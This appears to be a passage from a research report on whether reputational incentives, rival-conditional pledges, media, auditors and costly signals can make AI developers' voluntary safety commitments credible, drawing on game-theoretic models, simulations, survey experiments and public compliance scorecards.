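In Luo's games, h depends on what the players do, whereas so far it has been the same whether or not the developer keeps its pledge. Luo requires that good conduct be worthwhile, which means that the long-run player's chance of surviving the round, multiplied by the sum of its payoff in that round and everything it expects later, must be higher when it keeps its commitment. This must hold for each response the audience might reasonably make.

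Suppose outsiders see every breach, trust is worth 10 per round, and keeping the pledge reduces that payoff by 4. A developer that keeps the pledge has a 50 percent chance of surviving each round. It collects a round's payoff only if it survives, and does not otherwise discount the future. Keeping the pledge has an expected value of 6 over all rounds. Breaking it is worth 10 times the chance of surviving that round, because trust ends afterwards. If cutting corners brings a release forward and raises the developer's chance of staying in the contest to 70 percent, breaking the pledge is worth 7, so the developer breaks it. If cutting corners makes a ruinous accident more likely and lowers the chance to 30 percent, breaking the pledge is worth only 3, so the developer keeps it.

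Luo's other condition fails if the audience's response can depend on more than its current beliefs. In some equilibria, the long-run player then gets almost nothing, even when a credible commitment would be worth a great deal. The audience in these equilibria promises to reward the player later for revealing itself as an opportunist, although revealing itself will probably end the game at once.

Luo applies the conditions to a chain store that may go out of business if it lets a competitor in. If that risk is high enough, the store always fights and competitors stay away. An AI developer would resemble this store if broken pledges were a leading cause of AI companies' failure, but if companies more often fail because they fall behind, the same condition favors breaking the pledge. Luo does not resolve the case where the evidence is noisy.

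### Races in which nobody rewards restraint

Some models of the race omit reputation, which shows how strong the pressure to cut safety is without it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the teams' "enmity". A company that cares only about profit and would earn nothing if a rival won has an enmity of 1.

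When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 67 percent if teams know only their own capability or everyone's. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent without this knowledge and 83 percent with either kind. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero when they know no one's capability, 56 percent when they know only their own and 42 percent when they know everyone's.

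In this model, information makes the race more dangerous, a result its authors found surprising. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, whereas one that knows it is well ahead can be careful with less risk of losing. Safety frameworks call for published capability tests, which let an audience check a pledge, but in this model rivals could also use them to decide when to hurry. However, the teams play only once and have no customers, and nobody can respond later to what a team did. The model describes a contest in which h equals 1.

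*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 model of a race between two countries, includes a similar quantity called the "winner's advantage". A country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 minus this advantage. If the advantage is small, neither country has much reason to accept extra danger in order to win, so self-interest can favor a moratorium. For companies, the equivalent is how much business is left for the developer in second place.

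People behave somewhat as these models predict. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward by 1 unit and an unsafe one by 1.5, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeated the game with language models. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices always earned more in that round but raised the chance of losing everything at the end.

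Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered prediction about different levels of risk, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Company boards have more time and advice than the participants had, but the result suggests that a developer's position in the race may predict its conduct better than the size of the danger does.

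### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer deciding whether to keep a costly pledge may also ask whether doing so would make anyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this in a model of three laboratories. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. When they race, the laboratories devote 50 percent of their compute to capability research, pass through the dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent.

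If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would achieve. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the actual danger. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose one of the model's parameters so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research.

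Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, but the model contains no audience that could punish a breach. We can use its numbers to estimate how large a punishment would have to be. At the coordinated pace, arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, mostly by improving its chance of winning the prize. The laboratory bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.08 percent. A reputational penalty would therefore have to reduce the laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.7 percent for each month gained, and arrive while the laboratory still had something to lose.

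The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees, but the accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they barely change what each laboratory gains by hurrying. Even if every laboratory raised the share of compute it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk under racing would fall only to 53.6 percent, partly because they would respond by racing faster.

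A leader with a large enough head start can pause without being overtaken, for about 12 months in the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). That figure depends largely on an assumption about how quickly the follower, which starts six months behind, can catch up. Still, the result suggests that a promise of a short pause is easier to believe from a clear leader than from a company level with its rivals.

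### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to hold a model back whatever its rivals do, or only if they do the same. An unconditional promise is simpler to check, but it may leave the developer as the only one making sacrifices for safety. It also gives rivals no reason to hold back, since the developer will do so whether or not they do.

Askell and colleagues listed five things that make companies more likely to take precautions together: trust that others will reciprocate, large shared gains from doing so, little loss from being the only one, little advantage from skipping them while others do not, and a large shared loss if everyone skips. A small inequality shows how they interact. Let t be the chance that a rival reciprocates. A developer gets U if both take precautions and loses E if it takes them alone. It gets A if it alone skips them and loses D if both skip. Taking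 precautions pays if

tU − (1 − t)E ≥ tA − (1 − t)D.

With U = 4, A = 3, E = 5 and D = 2, the developer must be at least 75 percent confident that its rival will cooperate. If E, the loss from acting alone, falls from 5 to 3, 50 percent is enough. A conditional promise reduces this loss by letting the developer stop if its rival does not reciprocate. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, warns that one company's loss of trust can lead others to stop cooperating.

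Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show when the threat of a race can sustain mutual restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

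- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a safe pace indefinitely.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. One of the paper's examples falls inside this range, with α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and λ at 0.9. In that example, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races earns more by racing too (0.3448 per unit of its initial profit) than by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3396). If two level firms both kept to the safe pace, each would earn 0.40, which both would prefer but neither can achieve alone.

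An agreement between two firms to develop at a safe pace can enforce itself if each firm keeps to that pace until the other breaks the agreement, and then races forever. This resembles an audience permanently withdrawing its trust, except that the punishment comes from a competitor. A competitor is a long-run player, so Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee does not apply. The firms may settle on restraint or on racing, depending on what each expects of the other.

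Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms learn of each other's progress only when a model is deployed, one of them can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before the other responds. In the middle range, when the risk also has a low enough ceiling, restraint survives only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous applies to a single contest, where learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety. When competition continues, a firm that knows a rival will find out has a reason to maintain safety.

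A promise can also depend on a rival making the same promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds. In the main examples, safe development costs 1 a round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. Each round's progress yields a benefit of 4, which the developers share in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely can be slowed as punishment, while one that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty.

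Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. At this speed, when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, both developers would do better if both were safe, but each is drawn towards being unsafe. Commitments with sanctions greatly reduced unsafe development in this range. In the lower part of the range, the most successful strategy was to commit, act safely with a partner that had also committed, and punish that partner if it cheated. Developers using this strategy acted unsafely with anyone who refused to commit, so refusing brought no advantage over them.

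Sanctions were essential to the result. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers committed and then acted unsafely. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the sanction. To work as sanctions do in the model, the damage would have to slow the developer's progress, for instance by driving away researchers or raising the cost of capital.

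The model also treats unsafe development as socially desirable when the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, because it counts only the developers' own gains and losses. That is hard to accept for technology that could injure outsiders, and it weakens the case for not punishing developers that refuse to commit.

Conditional promises also have drawbacks. If a pledge lapses as soon as any of four rivals breaks a similar one, and each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping its pledge, the original pledge has only a 41 percent chance of remaining in force. The audience has to judge the rivals' conduct as well as the developer's, and the developer has an incentive to describe its rivals as reckless. Anthropic, for example, cited competitors when it revised its pause commitment. A condition is more credible if it names the rivals and the evidence that would release the developer,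 and if someone else decides whether that evidence exists.

### Whether profit pressure overrides pledges

Some critics conclude that safety frameworks deserve little attention because developers will always put profit first. They argue that staying at the frontier takes enormous sums, which only investors and cloud companies that expect a large return will provide. In their view, a developer that gave up profit for safety would lose its funding to one that did not, so even leaders who care about safety must act like profit maximizers and will discard a framework once it becomes inconvenient. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a related argument about pauses, that a company with very large compute bills has less freedom to delay a product. It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months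 to August 2026, much of it in commitments lasting years.

Profit pressure does not necessarily make a developer break its pledge. In the reputation models, the opportunistic type cares only about its own payoff, yet it keeps a pledge when the expected loss of trust exceeds the cost of compliance. Profit pressure changes that result only if it makes compliance more expensive, shortens the developer's horizon or comes from investors who place no value on trust. Large fixed obligations may well do the first two, but they also give the company more to lose if customers leave.

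Another reply is that safety can be a selling point. OpenAI's summary notes that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes, and much research that makes AI systems more predictable also makes them better products. Keeping a pledge that also improves the product may be profitable even for a developer with no reputation to protect. The reply is much weaker for a promise to withhold a model, since the developer cannot sell the model while it keeps the promise. It is also weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the people who chose the car.

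Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven in much of their analysis, but regard this as a worst case because the people who run and staff them have other motives. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Distrust is self-fulfilling in the same way in the keep-or-skip game when the audience never trusts the developer and the developer never keeps a pledge.

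## Simulations and experiments on audiences that reward safe developers

The reputation models assume that everyone sees the signal and that people who lose trust in the developer leave. In practice, somebody has to spend money or effort to find out what the developer did, and many people would rather leave that to others. Several recent simulations include this expense or effort. Separate experiments, mostly about threats between countries, test whether people find a commitment more believable when the sender has put something at stake.

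The simulations use evolutionary game theory. Each player follows a simple strategy, such as always building safely, rather than working out its best move. From time to time, it compares its earnings with those of another player in the same population. If the other player earned more, it is likely to copy that player's strategy, so profitable strategies spread. As Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trust AI Regulation?*, this method avoids assuming that everyone is fully rational and well informed. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so each threshold below is meaningful only relative to the other payoffs in its own model.

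### Users who pay for news coverage

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers and users without a government. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and building safely costs it an extra 0.1. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the media. Good coverage costs a user 0.1 and identifies a developer's conduct correctly 90 percent of the time. Bad coverage is free but no more accurate than chance.

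Only users who follow good coverage give developers a reason to be safe, because all other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike. A safe developer sells to 90 percent of these followers and an unsafe one to 10 percent, a difference worth 0.32 per follower. If safety costs an extra 0.1, safe development is more profitable when more than about 31 percent of users follow good coverage. If the extra cost doubles to 0.2, the share has to exceed 62 percent.

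This condition resembles the earlier one for noisy evidence, with a detection gap of 0.8, but has no discount factor. Users in the model see the coverage before they choose, so an unsafe developer loses the sale immediately. Coverage of an actual broken safety pledge may come long after customers have signed up, which would make it a weaker deterrent.

Paying for good coverage is the best choice for users only when between 41 and 82 percent of developers are safe. When fewer are safe, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and when more are safe, to adopt everything without checking. The simulations therefore ran in cycles. Good coverage made safe development profitable, users then stopped paying for coverage, and unsafe developers returned to exploit them until coverage was worth paying for again. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models trust as checking less often, similarly finds that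 developers can shift growing risks onto users who trust them fully.

In the simulations, cooperation broke down when the extra cost of safety rose above about 0.25 or the price of good coverage rose above about 0.35. The second limit looks high, because at these payoffs buying coverage is never a user's best choice once it costs more than about 0.21. Cooperation above that price probably depends on how the simulation models copying.

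The outcome also depended on the initial strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million combinations of them, and 38.6 percent ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one case, the population cycled if half the developers were safe at the start and collapsed if 45 percent were. In a version with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a strategy at random, populations recovered from collapse, even when they started with no safe developers and no adopters.

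The model includes only harm to the person using the product. Its real examples also concern users, such as Google's AI search feature suggesting they put glue on pizza. Many safety pledges mainly protect other people, so users would have little reason to pay for coverage of those pledges.

### What reporters and regulators gain from doing their job

Reporters also need a reason to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added reporters as a population with its own payoffs, alongside users, developers and regulators. In the model, reporters who investigate always make correct recommendations, while those who don't are wrong half the time. Reporters gain standing when their recommendations are correct and lose it when they are wrong.

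If all users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than half the sum of that gain and that loss. With the loss set at 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive gain, but one that costs 5 requires a gain of more than 9. When reporters investigate developers, safe development is stable without any regulation, as long as the developer's cost of safety (0.5 in the main examples) is less than its earnings from a sale (4).

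The result depends on readers eventually learning which reports were right. They often do when the reports concern product faults, but they may never learn whether a company skipped an internal test. Careful reporters then earn little more credibility than careless ones, so reporters have less incentive to investigate.

Reporters can instead investigate the regulators, but safe development then still depends on the regulators enforcing the rules. Alalawi and colleagues examined how users could give regulators a reason to do so. In their model, regulators receive a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts AI, for example through taxes on sales, and enforcing the rules costs them extra. If users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lax one, the lax regulator always earns more, however severe the fines for developers.

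Suppose instead that users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only under a diligent one. Once developers comply, a diligent regulator earns 4 minus the cost of enforcement and a lax one earns nothing, so enforcement is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. Alalawi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. When enforcement cost 0.5, users came to trust AI and developers built it safely. When it cost 5, discerning users were not enough to sustain safe development. The fine must also exceed what developers save by cutting corners, and in these simulations it was three times as large.

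Users in this model learn the regulator's record for free. The nearest equivalent for voluntary pledges would be large customers who buy only AI systems that a trusted evaluator has tested. These customers would need to know which evaluators do careful work, and somebody would have to pay for that information.

### Paying auditors for deterrence

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) show how paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to motivate them. They simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, with a government that requires every company to use an auditor but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a poor one never does. Being good costs an auditor 1 unit more. The companies can see an auditor's quality before they decide how safe to be.

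In the simulations, a government bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that an auditor caught had almost no effect on safety. Companies learned to behave safely under good auditors, who then caught nobody and lost money. The auditors stopped investing in quality, and the companies went back to behaving unsafely.

It works much better to pay all auditors 1.2 per company and take the money back from those who let an unsafe company through. A good auditor whose companies behave keeps 0.2 after its extra costs, while a poor auditor whose companies exploit it ends with nothing. The payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being good. Bova et al. call this a vigilant incentive, because the government must watch for violations that the auditors missed.

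The main example uses a 60 percent chance of disaster and a speed advantage of 1.5 for unsafe companies. Han and colleagues found that companies' individual and shared interests conflict in this range. In the example, vigilant payments greatly reduced unsafe development but did not eliminate it. Some auditors became complacent once companies behaved safely, and a good auditor lost money and gave up when companies stayed unsafe.

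A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred all unsafe development in that range. Bova et al. still prefer auditors, because the regulator also slowed companies whose risks were low. But when they added large harms to outsiders, such as harms equal to 20 percent of the benefit of having new AI sooner, auditing improved welfare by much more, and they conclude that overregulation stops being an important concern once such harms are large enough.

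The same problem can affect an auditor's reputation. Bova et al. warn that a rating system works like a bounty if it gives the highest marks to auditors who report unsafe behavior. An auditor known mainly for exposing scandals would struggle to show its value once developers kept their pledges. Its audience would need to credit it for uneventful audits and withdraw that credit when an incident revealed something it had missed. Because a voluntary pledge does not legally require a developer to use an auditor, the developer could also drop a strict one.

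### Language models in place of equations

Researchers have also run two of these models with language models making the choices. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game to three agents playing a user, a developer and a regulator. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral Large in others. The agents could not communicate.

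The results only partly agreed with the equations. When the game lasted one round and users could see the regulator's record, the equations predicted trust and safe development when the cost of enforcement was low (0.5) but not when it was high (5). GPT-4o agents tended to trust and comply at both costs, while Mistral agents mostly settled on no trust, unsafe development and lax regulation at both. The choice of language model therefore affected the results more than the cost of enforcement did.

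GPT-4o and Mistral agents still behaved differently when the game was repeated for ten rounds. Developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, and users played by GPT-4o showed little trust throughout. Among Mistral agents, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

Balabanova and colleagues found that agents' behavior matched the equations' predictions more closely in a one-round version of their game. Agents playing reporters investigated when accuracy improved their reputation enough, and developers mostly behaved safely when reporters investigated them. When reporters could investigate only regulators, developers behaved less safely than the equations predicted.

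Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the agents' choices depend on both the payoffs and attitudes to AI regulation absorbed from their training data, which would explain why the two models' results differ. That makes the agents poor substitutes for customers or company boards. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also far behind current models, so the results provide little evidence of how a newer system would play.

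### Signals that cost something

So far, the audience has learned about a developer from reporters, regulators or auditors, but a developer can also try to prove its own sincerity by sending a costly signal. This is a statement or act that would burden the developer more, or benefit it less, if it planned to break its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal and applies them to AI. The table shows how a developer could use each to support a pledge to have outside evaluators test every major model before release.

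| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | Whether its later conduct affects the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the pledge | Sign a contract to pay a large sum for any model released untested |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Build a testing facility that has no other use |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sign a five-year contract, with no right to cancel, to fund the evaluators' staff |
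| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the money by keeping the pledge | Deposit money with a third party, which returns it after the tests |

Tied hands and reducible costs change what the developer gains from a breach. In the keep-or-skip game, a trusted developer earns 3 in a single round by skipping its pledge and 2 by keeping it. A contractual penalty or a deposit of more than 1 makes keeping the pledge the better choice, even if the game is never repeated. A deposit also avoids the need to collect a penalty from a company that may dispute the breach.

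Sunk and installment costs don't affect the choice between keeping and breaking a pledge, since the developer pays them either way. They help outsiders identify sincere developers when only those developers would be willing to pay. Suppose outsiders see every breach and the discount factor is 0.9. Being trusted is worth 20 to a developer that will always keep its pledge, but only 3 to one that plans to break it at once. A testing facility that cost 10 would be worth building only for the sincere developer. This reasoning fails if the insincere developer expects to go undetected for years, or if the facility would have been useful for other reasons.

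CSET counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands. But when a pledge has no legal force, the penalty for breaking it is reputational, so it ties the developer's hands only if some audience would punish a breach.

### Whether people believe costly signals

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran a survey experiment on each of these kinds of signal, with 1,707 American adults in total. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text described one kind of cost and gave its size as 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each average below comes from roughly 140 people.

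| Kind of signal | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) | Difference between high and no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 (p < 0.001) |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 (p = 0.035) |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (p = 0.147) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 (p < 0.001) |

At the low cost level, only reducible costs made the threat significantly more believable. For the other kinds of signal, the low-cost version scored slightly below the free one, although the differences could easily be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for the idea that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. By the same logic, a small safety grant from a very rich company might do no more for its credibility than words alone.

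In the column for threats without any cost, the four descriptions amount to the same situation, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of signal except reducible costs. The wording evidently influenced people a good deal, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

People may also respond differently when they have money at stake. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) used games with real payoffs, played online and in a laboratory. Players randomly given a strong position were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of strength. Yet the players who received the threat were just as likely to back down without the payment as with it. The sunk cost in these games was 2, a level that also made no significant difference in the later survey. If audiences also overlook moderately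 expensive signals, a sincere developer gains little by sending one.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, put similar questions to members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the politicians judged a country's resolve, as they did for the public. The politicians differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were related more to their views on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. Regulators and investors may likewise judge the same safety pledge according to what they already think of AI companies.

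A safety pledge is a promise of restraint, which people may find harder to believe than a threat. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents saw mobilizing a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If the same bias applies to companies, developers would need to do more to establish a good reputation than these experiments on threats suggest, and a modest lapse could damage it.

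Experiments like these can show whether people draw the inference that signaling theory predicts, because random assignment separates the cost of a signal from everything else about the sender. Quek used unnamed countries to remove the influence of past reputation and existing beliefs. A real audience for a safety pledge knows the company and has seen some of its earlier conduct, rarely sees a figure for what the pledge costs, and may depend on the company's products. The size of an effect among strangers in a single encounter is therefore a poor guide to how much business a developer would lose.

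Credibility ratings also don't show whether people would punish a company. Someone may doubt a company's promise and still pay for its model every month. A survey about AI pledges would come closer to measuring a trust premium if it asked people to choose between products at stated prices, with the pledge and its backing varied at random. Even then, it would cover only buyers of AI products, and the same pledge might matter more to someone deciding whether to work for the company.

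## What public scoring and inside access reveal about compliance

Outsiders can see much more evidence of whether developers keep some commitments than others. Researchers and campaigners score companies on what the companies publish. Since October 2026, two developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

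### What outsiders can see

Publishing a safety framework or a system card is the most visible kind of compliance, because anyone can check whether the document is on the company's website. A breach almost always produces a bad signal and compliance almost never does, so the detection gap for such a promise is close to 1.

Outsiders can only partly see how thorough safety tests were and when they took place. A system card describes the tests the developer ran and chose to report. A reader may notice that a whole category of test is missing, but will struggle to tell how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether managers saw the results before approving the release.

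Outsiders know least about how a company protects its model weights and how its staff use unreleased models. Companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret. A model used only internally has no customers who might notice a problem, and it may not have a system card yet. A theft would reveal something about a company's security, but thieves might still rob a careful company or leave a careless one alone for years.

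A single document, such as a system card, can involve all three kinds of conduct. Anyone can check that the company published it, and experts can judge the tests it describes. Almost nobody outside the company can check whether staff ran the tests as described, or what they did with the model in the months before release.

### Scoring sixteen companies on public evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. The commitment on securing model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

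A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish. They counted evidence up to 31 December 2024.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Since about half of the final scores were 1, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If two people who have studied a promise closely often disagree about whether a company kept it, the company will usually have grounds to dispute an accusation that it broke the promise.

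OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, but it signed in July 2024, so it had only five months to publish anything before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52 percent across all 16 companies in the published version. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

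The next table gives the average score for each commitment. The last column is a rough judgment of whether compliance would normally leave public evidence.

| Commitment | Average score (percent) | Does compliance normally show? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92 | Yes |
| Public reporting on models | 64 | Yes, the promise is to publish |
| Research on societal risks | 55 | Partly |
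| Information sharing | 53 | Partly |
| Red-teaming | 35 | Partly |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35 | Usually |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 | Yes |
| Weight security | 17 | Rarely |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and so met most of that commitment without doing anything. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent.

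The figure for weight security is also uncertain. According to the published abstract, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, which gives the average of 17 percent. A table in the longer version gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23 percent. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of the eight.

### What a zero means

A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights, because the score means only that the researchers found no adequate public statement about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing a security system in detail can help thieves. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories hardly develop models, so the weight security commitment made little sense for them.

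A company's silence is stronger evidence of noncompliance when keeping the commitment depends on publicity. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. A company could run such a program without announcing it, but it would receive few reports, so it has a strong reason to advertise.

When a company scores zero because it has published nothing, how much the audience should learn from that depends on the commitment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30 percent of companies that protect their weights publish proof of it, and 5 percent of the others publish something that passes for proof. An audience that initially saw a 50 percent chance that a company protects its weights should lower that to 42 percent if the company is silent. If instead 95 percent of companies with a reward program advertise it, and 5 percent of those without one appear to have one, silence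 should lower the audience's estimate that a company has a program from 50 to 5 percent.

The public reporting commitment provides the best evidence of actual breaches. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship model. Because the companies promised to publish, a missing report is itself a breach if the promise covered that model.

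The promise to publish reports on models may not always have applied. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited its model-specific promises to models more powerful than any then on the market. The first seven signatories could therefore have released weaker models without reporting on them. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which made the promise harder to avoid. Nine of the eleven companies without published safety evaluations joined that month or later.

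A score of 1 can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research. Kahn had already reported that its Superalignment team never received the promised computing power, but the scoring rules excluded press reports.

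Even a correct score does not show that the pledge changed anything. A company might have published its models' capabilities to attract customers even if it had promised the White House nothing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment, partly to show what the companies did because of it.

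Treating silence as failure could still improve conduct, because it gives a company that keeps its promise a reason to show it. To apply the formal condition, suppose that trust is worth 10 a round, the discount factor is 0.9, and an audience withdraws its trust from any company that publishes no proof of weight security. At the disclosure rates above, 95 percent of careless companies and 70 percent of careful ones would be silent, so reputation could sustain a promise only if keeping it cost no more than 2.4 a round. If the threat of losing trust led careful companies to publish proof 80 percent of the time, that limit would rise to 7.1.

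At least one company met each of the three security indicators, and Wang and colleagues infer that others could disclose more without weakening their security against theft. But if careless companies responded with reassuring statements of their own, and 40 percent of those companies passed for careful, the limit would fall back to 5.6. Scoring companies on what they publish about themselves works only if false assurances are rare.

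### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies more broadly. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so the Index is a deliberate attempt to supply the public signal that reputational incentives depend on.

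Staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey about matters they leave unclear, such as whistleblower protection, outside testing and internal use of models. Seven experts then read the evidence and graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The final scores average their grades on a scale where A is 4.0 and F is 0.

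| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

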